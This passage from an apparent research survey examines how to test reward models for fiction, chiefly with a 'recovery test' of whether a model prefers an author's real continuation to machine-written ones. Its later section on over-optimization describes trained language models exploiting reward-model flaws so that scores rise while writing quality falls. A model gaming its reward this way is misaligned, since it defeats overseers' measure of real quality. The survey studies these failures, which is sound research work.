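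A plan might earn a reward for general advice that makes any chapter of fiction easier to predict. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) addresses this by adding a penalty if the plan also raises the probability of a random chapter from another book. The adjusted reward resembles the score that Fan and colleagues' method learns, because both measure how specifically the real continuation fits the preceding text.

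An incidental finding supports the recovery test's main assumption. In early trials, annotators almost always preferred the author's real chapter to the machine versions, so Gurung and Lapata stopped collecting those comparisons. The machine chapters came from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the human ones from popular or acclaimed novels. With generators this weak and authors this accomplished, a perfect judge of quality would have a pairwise accuracy close to 100%, but stronger generators could lower that figure considerably.

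However, this method doesn't produce a reward model that could be tested for recovery. Its reward requires the author's next chapter, so it can't score a continuation of an unfinished story.

### How to test a model trained this way

A recovery test is a poor measure of quality for a reward model trained to score originals above generated alternatives, because the test repeats the training task. Success on new texts would show that the model had not simply memorized the old ones, but a detector of machine prose would also succeed if the generator stayed the same. Changing the generator makes the test harder, but the new generator may share habits with the old one, so the model could still achieve a high recovery rate by detecting machine prose. A low rate would be more informative, since it would mean that the model had failed to learn or generalize the distinction it was trained to make.

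A recovery test would be less circular for a model trained like Fan and colleagues', because the rejected text in its training was also written by humans. The test could show whether learning which continuations fit also helps a model prefer the author's continuation to a plausible rival. Fan and colleagues did not run this test.

In either case, the developer needs a test in which authorship gives no clue to the right answer. The best-of-16 experiment in *StoryAlign* is a good template. A single generator writes several continuations of each prefix, people rank them without seeing the reward model's scores, and the reward model is right when it picks a continuation that they ranked highly. This requires human labels, which training on real text was supposed to avoid, but far fewer than training a reward model on human preferences would.

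## How can a reward model pass or fail for the wrong reasons?

A reward model may rank the original first because its base model memorized the book, or last because the author uses unusual punctuation. Neither result would show how well it judges prose. An experimenter can check for each problem with a control, an extra measurement that comes out differently if the problem is present.

### Surface cues

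Small differences in form can give away the original even when every candidate makes sense. The story cloze task, a 2016 test of whether computers can follow simple stories, had a similar problem. Crowdworkers read the first four sentences of a five-sentence story and wrote one ending that fit and one that didn't. A system then had to pick the fitting one. The designers' nine baseline methods all scored close to chance. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a classifier on sentence length, word patterns and four-character sequences from the endings alone. Without seeing the stories, it picked the fitting ending 72.4% of the time, where chance is 50%.

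Another of their experiments resembles a recovery test with human-written alternatives. The classifier had to separate endings that authors wrote for their own stories from suitable endings that other people added later, and it was right 68.5% of the time. The authors' own endings averaged 11 words, compared with 8.75 for the added ones. People seem to write differently when they continue someone else's story, so hiring writers to produce the alternatives wouldn't remove the cues.

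Language models used similar shortcuts on *HellaSwag* (2019), a commonsense benchmark with nearly the same format as a recovery test. Each item has the opening of a video description or how-to article, its real continuation and three machine-written ones. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the openings and found that about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. One large model, Qwen 2.5 32B, picked the real continuation about 84% of the time with the opening and 62% without it, compared with 25% by chance.

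To control for surface cues, the experimenter can build a scorer that sees only features such as length, punctuation, paragraph breaks and the last few characters, train it on half the texts, and have it score the other half. If the scorer does no better than chance, those features probably don't explain a reward model's high recovery rate. The nine methods that failed on the story cloze task show that the choice of features matters, so character sequences are worth including.

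Even if the cue scorer does well, the reward model may not rely on the cues. To check, the experimenter can split the pairs by which continuation the cue scorer rates higher. Suppose the cue scorer rates the original higher in 68% of pairs, and the reward model does so in 85% of those pairs but only 40% of the others. The reward model's overall pairwise accuracy is 71%, but it does worse than chance when the cues favor the alternative. This is strong evidence that it relies on the cues, though not proof, because some cues accompany better writing.

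A more direct control is to change a text's form but keep its words. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks among the features that can bias reward models. An experimenter could merge each candidate's paragraphs into one and score the candidates again. If the scores change by as much as the usual gap between candidates, formatting could be determining many of the rankings.

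Length is harder to isolate because adding words to a story changes its content. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by using mathematics, where a correct answer can be short or long. A reward model with no length bias should choose correct answers over incorrect ones equally often in both cases. For stories, the practical solution is to match the candidates' lengths, but other cues may remain. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a reward model for one bias can make it rely more on related features, so the experimenter should run the cue scorer again after matching lengths.

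Paraphrasing every candidate with the same language model can remove many cues at once. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that disguising superficial cues such as word choice made judges less likely to favor their own incorrect answers. Some of the preference remained because judges could still recognize their own answers by the opinions in them.

If pairwise accuracy falls from 90% to 55% after paraphrasing, the reward model may have been relying on surface style. But paraphrasing may also have made the originals worse, removing a good reason to prefer them. For example, "Then he wrote: wind north, one ship, not moving" might become the weaker "He then recorded a northerly wind and a single stationary vessel." To tell these explanations apart, people should compare some of the paraphrased pairs. If they still prefer the paraphrased originals and the reward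 model doesn't, it was probably relying on surface style.

Paraphrasing can also help show why a reward model failed. If paraphrasing raises the recovery rate from 10% to 30%, the model had probably been favoring the alternatives for their machine-written style.

### Memory

Reward models usually start from language models trained on huge collections of text, which may include the originals. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models recognise text they may have trained on, using passages from 165 books. Each item had a real passage and three paraphrases by Claude 2, and a language model had to identify the real one. The researchers presented the four passages in all 24 possible orders, because models tend to choose answers in certain positions.

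ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 were right 72% and 73% of the time on books that were probably in their training data. Ten people who tried a sample of the items averaged 34%, where chance is 25%. The models did better on older books while the people did better on recent ones, so the older passages were probably not just easier to identify. But some of the people were not native English speakers, which may have made older prose harder for them.

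These items closely resemble a recovery test, but Duarte and colleagues told the models to find the real passage. Their results show that a model can recognize text it has seen, but they don't show that it would give that text a higher reward. Recognition also depends on the text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) applied the method to GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia passages and got a score of only 0.55, where chance is 0.5.

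Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found large differences between books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books, giving each model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

p = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y₅₀ | x, y₁…y₄₉)

They counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. An experimenter can use the reward model's base model to make the same calculation for the texts in a recovery test.

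The generator can also have memorised the original text. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce nearly the whole *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. If this model wrote the alternatives for that book, some could copy the original. The experimenter should discard any alternative that shares a long run of words with the original.

The main control for memory is to use texts published after the training cutoffs of both the reward model and the generator. Unpublished stories are safer, because official cutoffs can be wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) notes that developers may update a model without changing its stated cutoff, and that OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include later material.

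A lower recovery rate on newer texts suggests that the reward model remembers the older ones, but *OLMo-Detect* (2026) cautions that vocabulary, topic and style also change over time. Even books from the same period can differ depending on when they went online. *SoK* (2024), a study of methods for identifying training data, compared public-domain books that a model had trained on with books from the same period that went online later. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97. After the researchers removed the first and last tenth of each book, it was still 0.89. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes similar differences in other test sets.

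To allow for such differences, the experimenter can also score the texts with a reward model too old to have seen any of them. Suppose the newer reward model's recovery rate is 50% on texts from before its cutoff and 35% on texts from after it. If the older model's rate falls from 40% to 28% on the same texts, differences between the texts could explain about 12 points of the newer model's 15-point drop, and memory might explain the other three.

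### Predictable text

Text generated at a low temperature tends to be more predictable than an author's, so a reward model that favors predictable text will rank the original too low. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the language models in its experiments gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, whether or not they had generated it.

Predictability is probably only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared a judge's preferences between answers in different languages with the difference in the answers' log perplexity. The correlations were about −0.3 to −0.4, so predictability accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences.

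The control is to score each candidate by its likelihood under a base model:

score = average of log p(token | prefix and earlier tokens)

The experimenter should first match the candidates' lengths, because Chizhov and colleagues found that longer answers tend to have higher average log-likelihoods, and then sort the branch points by how much less probable the original is than the alternatives. If the reward model recovers half the originals when this gap is small and almost none when it is large, it may be rewarding predictability, or it may be right to reject those originals, since improbable text can be bad. If human raters like the improbable originals as much as the probable ones, predictability is the more likely explanation.

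The same scores can also help detect memorisation. Original continuations should usually be less probable than alternatives sampled at low temperature, so if the base model gives the originals higher likelihoods, they may have been in its training data.

A second likelihood score measures how well a continuation fits its prefix by dividing the continuation's probability given the prefix by its probability without the prefix. Schwartz and colleagues used a language model to choose endings in the story cloze task. They were right 55% of the time when they chose the ending with the higher probability given the story, and 67.7% of the time when they chose the ending with the higher ratio. When Fan and colleagues train on web text, they reward something close to this ratio. A reward model that nearly always agrees with the ratio may be judging fit more than quality.

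### The choice of generator

A weak generator makes a recovery test too easy, because a reward model can reject implausible endings without being able to judge the quality of writing. The original GPT, from 2018, wrote the wrong endings in *HellaSwag*. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 10,042 validation items, and it flagged implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them. One ending recommended "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car.

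Using several generators of increasing strength shows whether the result depends on weak alternatives. Suppose people prefer the original in 90% of pairs with the weakest generator and 60% with the strongest. A reward model that judges quality well should also prefer the original less often as the generators get stronger. If it still prefers the original in 95% of pairs with every generator, it is probably detecting machine text. If its rate falls to 30% with the strongest generator, it probably favors something about that generator's style.

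The reward model may also favor text from its own base model or a closely related one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reanalyzes an experiment in which five language models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, then chose between machine and human descriptions. After accounting for each model's general preference for machine text and the general appeal of each model's writing, models favored their own text by 1.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no such effect. The models' shared preference for machine text was much larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

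Preferences for related models may be stronger. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, the judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, although they never rated their own output.

Apparent favoritism can have other causes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were objectively better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out that a judge may choose a wrong answer because it can't solve the problem. When they compared judges' votes for their own answers with the same judges' votes for other models' answers, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

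To separate family bias from these effects, the experimenter can test several reward models against generators from each of their families. Here are some invented pairwise accuracies:

| Reward model | Llama generator | Qwen generator |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama | 55% | 70% |
| Built on Qwen | 65% | 60% |

The average is 57.5% when the reward model and generator come from the same family and 67.5% when they don't. Each reward model and each generator appears once in each average, so a better reward model or a stronger generator can't explain the difference by itself.

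A real experiment should include more models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* estimates that a design with five generators and five judges would have a 66% chance of detecting a five-point own-model bias with 200 comparisons per combination. Using 3,000 comparisons per combination would raise the chance to 85%, and so would using eight models and keeping 200 comparisons per combination.

### Is the original really better?

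How often the original really is the better text depends on the writers and the readers.

Experts usually seem to prefer professional fiction to machine stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues' writing benchmark includes expert judgments from the 2024 study *Art or Artifice?*. The AI-text detector Pangram always picks the text that looks more human, and its picks matched the experts' on nearly all the pairs of human and machine stories in this set. The experts must therefore have nearly always preferred the human story.

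Ordinary readers may disagree that the original text is better, as the lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment did. Human-written references can also be poor for other kinds of text. Chizhov and colleagues cite an evaluation in which people rated the reference summaries in XSum, a summarization benchmark, below machine-written ones.

As a control, people compare a random sample of originals and alternatives. They read the prefix and two continuations in random order, without knowing who wrote either. The participants should resemble the reward model's intended readers, and the experimenter should ask them afterwards whether they recognized the text.

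If people prefer the original continuation in only half the pairs, authorship doesn't predict their preferences. If they prefer it in 150 of 200 pairs, but the reward model also chooses it in 40 of the 50 where they don't, the reward model is probably responding to authorship.

### Pairs of human texts

A companion test can avoid machine-written text. *LitBench*, by Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), has 2,480 pairs of stories by Reddit users. Both stories in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better.

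The researchers kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes and removed pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. They also required the more popular story to be the later one, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. The more popular story was still longer in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular.

| Scorer | Agreement with votes (chance 50%) |
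|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model trained for the task | 78% |
| Generative reward model trained for the task | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |

The trained reward models learned from 43,827 other pairs. The generative one outputs its choice as a token instead of a score. A version that explained its reasoning first did worse, at 72%.

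A reward model can't pass on these pairs by detecting machine text, but upvotes also depend on humor, timing and an author's reputation. In a separate experiment, crowdworkers compared the stories that the Bradley–Terry reward model scored highest and lowest in sets of 64 machine-written ones. They preferred the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model generalizes to new stories, but the advantage is small for a comparison between extremes.

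Their best reward model also did poorly when a pair included machine text. It chose the famous author over the student in 66.8% of Style Mimic pairs, but over the machine in 50.2% of Synthetic Mirror pairs, which is no better than chance. Skywork-Reward had the opposite pattern. A recovery test therefore can't replace a test on human pairs. If a reward model has a high recovery rate but does no better than chance on human pairs, it may be relying on differences between human and machine text.

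The *LitBench* test stories date from 2023 or later. Newer base models may have trained on them, so an experimenter should check for memorisation here as well.

### Damaged originals

Another companion test compares each original with a deliberately damaged copy. In the lighthouse story, the experimenter could put the keeper's final entry before he sharpens the pencil, or have him record a ship on a day described as having none. The author and most of the words stay the same, so the damage should account for any difference in score.

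Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a similar test on machine-written passages that professional writers had edited. They undid the edits, about eight per passage, then restored them one at a time. WQRM's median score rose by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale with each restored edit, or about 1.6 points for eight edits. Its training data included only unedited and fully edited versions, so it generalized to partly edited ones. But the training edits came from the same collection as the test edits, so the model might not detect other kinds of damage.

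An experimenter can vary the type and amount of damage. If a reward model lowers its score for spelling mistakes but not for contradictions, it is missing problems with the plot. Its score should also fall further as the number of contradictions grows.

If a language model rewrites the original to damage it, the reward model may respond to the machine style instead of the damage. This problem is smaller if the language model rewrites both versions and puts the flaw in only one. A reward model that has memorised the original could also detect that the damaged copy has changed, so recent or unpublished texts are best here too.

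Finally, people need to confirm that the damaged version is worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares preference models with people by exaggerating one feature of a response at a time, such as jargon, and measuring how often a model's choice between the two versions differs from most people's.

### Which results would expose a problem?

| Possible problem | Control | Result that suggests the problem |
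|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Score candidates by surface features alone | The reward model succeeds mainly where those features favor the original |
| Formatting | Change the formatting but keep the words | Scores change as much as they usually differ between candidates |
| Human or machine style | Paraphrase every candidate with one model | The reward model stops preferring the originals, but people still prefer them |
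| Memory | Use texts from after the training cutoff | The recovery rate falls more than it does for an older reward model |
| Preference for predictable text | Score candidates by a base model's likelihood | Less probable originals do worse with the reward model but not with people |
| Weak generator | Use several generators of increasing strength | Accuracy is high only with weak generators |
| Family bias | Test several reward models with related and unrelated generators | Originals lose more often to text from the reward model's own family |
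| Original is not better | Have people compare candidates blind | People often prefer the alternatives |
| Detection of machine text | Use pairs of human texts | Accuracy is near chance despite a high recovery rate |
| Insensitivity to flaws | Compare originals with damaged copies | Damaged copies score as high as the originals |

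## How does the test compare with other evaluations of reward models?

A recovery test labels texts by authorship, whereas the best-known benchmarks mostly take chat prompts, compare machine-written responses, and label those by votes or checks of correctness. Some of the benchmarks' developers have also measured how well scores predict results when developers use the reward model.

### One correct response in four

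In five of its six domains, *RewardBench 2* has the same format as a recovery test with three alternatives, because each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people typed to chatbots. The developers confirmed that the prompts don't overlap with twenty common tests of language models. If they did overlap, a reward model that had seen those tests in training could do well on both the tests and the benchmark, which would exaggerate the benchmark's predictive power.

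| Domain | Items | How the developers decided which responses were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | The most common answer counted as correct, and a person checked every item |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied rubrics for when to refuse a request |
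| Focus | 495 | Incorrect responses answered a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | People checked the answers |

The Ties domain tests reward models on questions with several correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a reward model shouldn't strongly prefer "red" to "green". To do well, it has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a margin larger than the spread among the correct answers. Most branch points in a story also have several good continuations, but a recovery test treats only the author's as correct.

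The final score is the average over the six domains. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the highest score was 77.2%, from a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge. The same model got 55.3% on precise instructions. These scores are more than a year old, so they don't show what current models can do.

To find out whether the benchmark predicts best-of-N results, the developers generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They had 113 reward models each pick a response, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. This is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark can distinguish between two good ones, because the 113 models had a wide range of scores and correlations usually shrink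 when the candidates are similar.

The benchmark was a weaker guide to reinforcement learning, where a low score was a useful warning but a high score did not guarantee success. The developers used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and averaged its results over nine tests. The language model scored 54.1 before training, and a version trained directly on preference pairs scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the language model to about the level of the preference-trained version. Some reward models with top benchmark scores produced much worse results because they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained.

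A high score on *RewardBench 2* doesn't guarantee good judgment of stories either. Six of the scorers tested on StoryRMB, the four-story benchmark described earlier, also appear in the *RewardBench 2* results, though perhaps in slightly different versions. The three that scored highest on *RewardBench 2*, all above 70%, scored lowest on StoryRMB.

### Votes and a full training experiment

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has two sources of labels. One is 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed language models and choose the better one. The votes cover responses by 20 models.

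The other source is a set of questions on general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following, with answers that software can check. For each of 2,555 questions, the benchmark has 32 responses from a single language model, some correct and some incorrect. Because one model wrote all 32, a reward model can't succeed by recognizing a better model's style, whereas a recovery test doesn't rule out success based on style.

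The researchers then ran the experiment that benchmarks are meant to replace, using nine reward models to train language models. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and scored them with each reward model. For each reward model, they built a training set that paired its top-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each set using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

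The untrained Llama had an Arena score of 1178, and the nine trained models scored between 1172 and 1216. The best trained model's 38-point lead over the untrained one corresponds to winning about 55% of votes, so even the best reward model produced only a modest improvement. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained model, but within the margin of error.

Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the final Arena scores. The researchers also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models and compared its ranking with the one from the votes. The agreement between the rankings was almost unrelated to the results of training. A reward model can rank the 20 models well overall but often be wrong about individual pairs of responses, and training uses the individual comparisons. This supports reporting pairwise accuracy at individual branch points in a recovery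 test.

The researchers also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average did. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. An experimenter running a recovery test should therefore report results by genre. If pairwise accuracy is 80% on essays and 45% on ghost stories, an overall figure of 62.5% hides the reward model's weakness on ghost stories.

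Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the results of training. With only nine reward models, a standard 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. They also compared many combinations of metrics and categories, and the best of many correlations tends to be stronger than it would be in a new experiment. Among these nine strong reward models, they found that scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training, which is another reason for caution.

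### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks also include evidence of how well they predict results, but the strength of that evidence depends heavily on the statistic used. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N and 0.37 with that in PPO (1 is perfect agreement). On NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking, it scored 0.92 and 0.93. But two older datasets with Spearman correlations between 0.03 and 0.14 still had NDCG scores of 0.66 to 0.70, so NDCG can be high even when two rankings agree only weakly overall.

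*PRMB* (2026) covers long counseling dialogues, which makes it one of the few benchmarks that test judgments deep into a text. To check the benchmark, the researchers had reward models choose from 16 responses and graded the choices with BERTScore, a measure of similarity to a reference text. They acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether a response is suitable for therapy. This check shares the recovery test's main weakness, because it gives a lower grade to a good response that differs from the reference.

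When judges explain their verdicts, it may help to check the explanations too. *R-Align* (2026) found that judges' accuracy on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the results of training on their scores, while a stricter measure that also took the judges' reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95. However, the judges' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation for a correlation to detect. In a recovery test, an experimenter could read a sample of a judge's explanations. If the judge picked the unmoving ship because it "clearly states the keeper's emotions", its correct verdict would deserve little credit.

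In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) examine a reward model's internal state instead of comparing responses. They freeze the model and train a small classifier to predict one of six qualities of a response, such as helpfulness, coherence or verbosity, from the state that the model uses to calculate its score. High accuracy means that the state contains information about that quality. The researchers report that results on this benchmark correlate strongly with those of PPO training. However, the state could contain information about coherence that has little effect on the score. A recovery test uses only the score, so it would not reveal this information, but best-of-N also chooses responses by their scores.

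### Why accuracy on fixed texts can mislead

Every evaluation so far uses texts written before the reward model could influence them. Training then leads the language model to write more of whatever the reward model overrates. Over-optimization occurs when the scores keep rising but the writing gets worse.

A flaw in a reward model can have little effect on the recovery test or best-of-N selection and still be disastrous in reinforcement learning. In an invented example, a reward model adds five points to any continuation that ends by stating a moral, and the generator does this once in every 1,000 continuations. A recovery test with 2,000 branch points and 6,000 alternatives would include about six morals, which could change the recovery rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. In best-of-16, a moral would be available in just 1.6% of selections. But if reinforcement learning reaches the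 optimum of Ziegler and colleagues' objective with β = 0.5, it multiplies the odds of a moral by exp(5/0.5), or about 22,000, and 96% of continuations end with one.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured over-optimization in story writing. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert and graded the stories out of 100. Training directly on the expert's grades raised the average grade by 39 points, which the researchers treated as the maximum improvement. They then trained on cheaper reward models instead, and used the expert only to improve those reward models and track real progress.

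| Reward model | Share of the 39 points gained |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the expert's grading instructions | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B with rubrics that the researchers updated during training | Up to 35% |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 3,000 to 9,000 of the expert's written evaluations, then on more during training | About 80% |
| The same, starting with 20,000 evaluations | 100% |

The first reward model's scores correlated positively with the expert's before training began, so it would have looked useful in a test on ordinary samples. Training with it raised the expert's grades by only about three points before they started to fall. Another reward model learned from the same number of stories as the one in the last row, but only from the expert's numerical grades. Its agreement with the expert rose sharply after every update, but each time over-optimization began again within 200 training steps.

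Ye and Benton also derive why agreement before training is informative but insufficient. For a small training step of size η, the change in true quality is approximately

change ≈ η × average of [true reward × (proxy score − average proxy score for the same prompt)]

The proxy score is the score used in training. The average is positive if, among the language model's current responses to a prompt, those with higher proxy scores also tend to be better. A test on ordinary samples can measure this relationship for the first training step. After that, the language model writes different texts, and the relationship may weaken or reverse. In the experiments, agreement between the reward model and the expert fell during training, and it fell faster for the reward models that were easier to exploit.

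The study has limits as evidence about literature. A language model played the expert, and its grades for the same story typically varied by 4 to 5 points. The researchers ran each method only once or twice. Even training on the expert's grades eventually made the stories less varied, so the researchers stopped that training early. The expert was therefore also an imperfect measure of good writing.

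A recovery test is poorly suited to finding this problem because neither the originals nor ordinary alternatives include the texts that training would produce. An experimenter can get closer to those texts by generating 64 continuations of each prefix and having people compare the highest-scoring one with a randomly chosen one. If people prefer the random continuation, the reward model is already overrating something. In the example with the moral, one of the 64 continuations would contain the moral for only about 6% of prefixes, so even this check would need a few hundred prefixes.

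### Methods that work backwards

Like the recovery test, some scoring methods work backwards from a response, but they are ways to build a reward model rather than evaluate one.

FLIP, the method in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, shows a language model only the response and has it guess the instruction. The response's score is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, measured as F1. This combines the share of guessed words that are correct with the share of real words that the guess includes. If the real instruction is "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper" and the guess is "Write a story about a lonely keeper", they share six words, so F1 is 2 × 6 / (8 + 7), or 0.8. If the response had drifted into describing a shipwreck, the guess would probably share fewer words with the instruction.

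The researchers tested FLIP with 13 small models on four domains of *RewardBench 2*. They left out Ties because its responses are single words, and Safety because it is hard to infer the instruction from a correct refusal. They report an average relative improvement of 79.6% over using the same models as judges, but the judges' accuracy was very low. Three kinds of judge scored 17% to 21%, below the 25% expected by chance, and FLIP scored 34.5%. Most of the gain came from the Focus domain, where the incorrect responses are off-topic. FLIP scored 59.6% there, but only 23% to 28% in the other three domains.

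FLIP also worked better than a judge as a reward for reinforcement learning. Training with it raised a language model's average score on five tests from 62.3 to 64.6 or 64.9, depending on the size of the reward model. Judges of the same sizes raised it to 63.5 or 64.1. FLIP is limited for fiction, because thousands of stories of very different quality could lead to the guess "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper", and it would give them all a perfect score.

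Reverse Reward uses probabilities instead of a guess. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained a language model to read and write from right to left, so that it predicts each token from the ones that follow. Given an answer, it can calculate the probability of the prompt. They combined this with the probability of the answer according to an ordinary model:

score = P(answer | prompt)^(1 − λ) × P(prompt | answer)^λ

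where λ sets the weight of the reverse model. If both models estimated the same distribution perfectly, Bayes' theorem would give

log score = log P(answer | prompt) − λ log P(answer) + constant

The second term lowers the score of answers that would be likely after any prompt. At λ = 1, the score is the measure of fit that Fan and colleagues' training on web text approximates.

An earlier paper, *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024), explains what the reverse probability adds. If a developer trains a language model to maximize the probability it already gives its answers, while limiting how far it can change, the model becomes more likely to give the answers it already favored. Using the reverse probability as the reward instead shifts the model towards answers from which the question is easier to recover.

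Yin and colleagues tested Reverse Reward by using it to choose from 64 solutions to each problem on four mathematics tests. In every case, it did at least as well as the ordinary model's single most probable solution. The strongest of the three solvers, for example, improved from 78.0% to 80.8% on a set of 500 problems and from 16.7% to 23.3% on the AIME competition. AIME has only 30 problems, so the second gain amounts to two problems. The researchers didn't compare the method with a trained reward model.

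They also used the scores to choose between partial solutions step by step, as Weave does with text. One solver got 6.7% of the AIME problems right this way, compared with 16.7% when the method chose between complete solutions. They suggest that the search discarded promising solutions too early. The difference is only three problems, but it fits the evidence from earlier sections that partial text is harder to score.

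Both methods could serve as scorers in a recovery test, with the prefix in place of the prompt, but they might do badly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the prose. For example, the alternative in which the lighthouse keeper writes the same entry again repeats much of the prefix, so the prefix is easier to reconstruct from it. The continuation with the unmoving ship gives fewer clues to the eleven uneventful days before it.

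### What the recovery test adds and lacks

| Evaluation | Source of labels | Texts compared | Check against results in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Programs, language models and people | Responses to chat prompts | Best-of-16 with 113 reward models, PPO with 17 |
| Frick and colleagues | Votes and verifiable answers | Responses to chat prompts and test questions | DPO with nine reward models |
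| Wang and colleagues | Existing ratings of six qualities | None (a classifier labels single responses) | PPO |
| StoryRMB | People and language models | Four complete stories with the same premise | Best-of-16 with a few reward models |
| LitBench | Reader upvotes | Pairs of complete human stories | Choices from 64 machine stories by one reward model |
| Recovery test | Authorship | An original and alternatives after the same prefix | None so far |

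The recovery test's clearest advantage is that its labels do not require human votes. Two hundred stories provide 2,000 branch points, and an experimenter can replace the stories with newly published ones whenever the old ones may have entered training data. People may also have to compare a sample of originals and alternatives, but a few hundred comparisons are still far fewer than the 16,038 votes that Frick and colleagues used.

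The test also covers judgments that depend on something many pages earlier and choices in the middle of a text, both of which the other evaluations in the table mostly leave out. StoryRMB and LitBench use fiction, but a reward model that ranks complete stories well may still be poor at choosing the next paragraph.

However, a recovery test measures almost nothing about how well a reward model judges whether a response follows instructions. The lighthouse story wasn't written to a user's instructions. If a user asked for the next paragraph from the ship's point of view, the original would be the wrong answer, however well written. The test also doesn't measure how well a reward model judges safety, and its results could even be misleading. A thriller might describe how to make a poison in so much detail that a developer would want a language model to refuse to write the passage, but a recovery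 test would still count a high score for the original as a success.

Researchers would need experiments to find out whether recovery rates predict anything about a reward model in use. A relatively cheap one would collect human rankings of several continuations by one generator, as suggested earlier for trained reward models. Researchers could use the same rankings to grade the choices of any number of reward models, then compare those grades with recovery rates. They would need many reward models to get a precise answer. With 50, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 would run from about 0.63 to 0.86, much narrower than the interval from Frick and colleagues' nine reward models.
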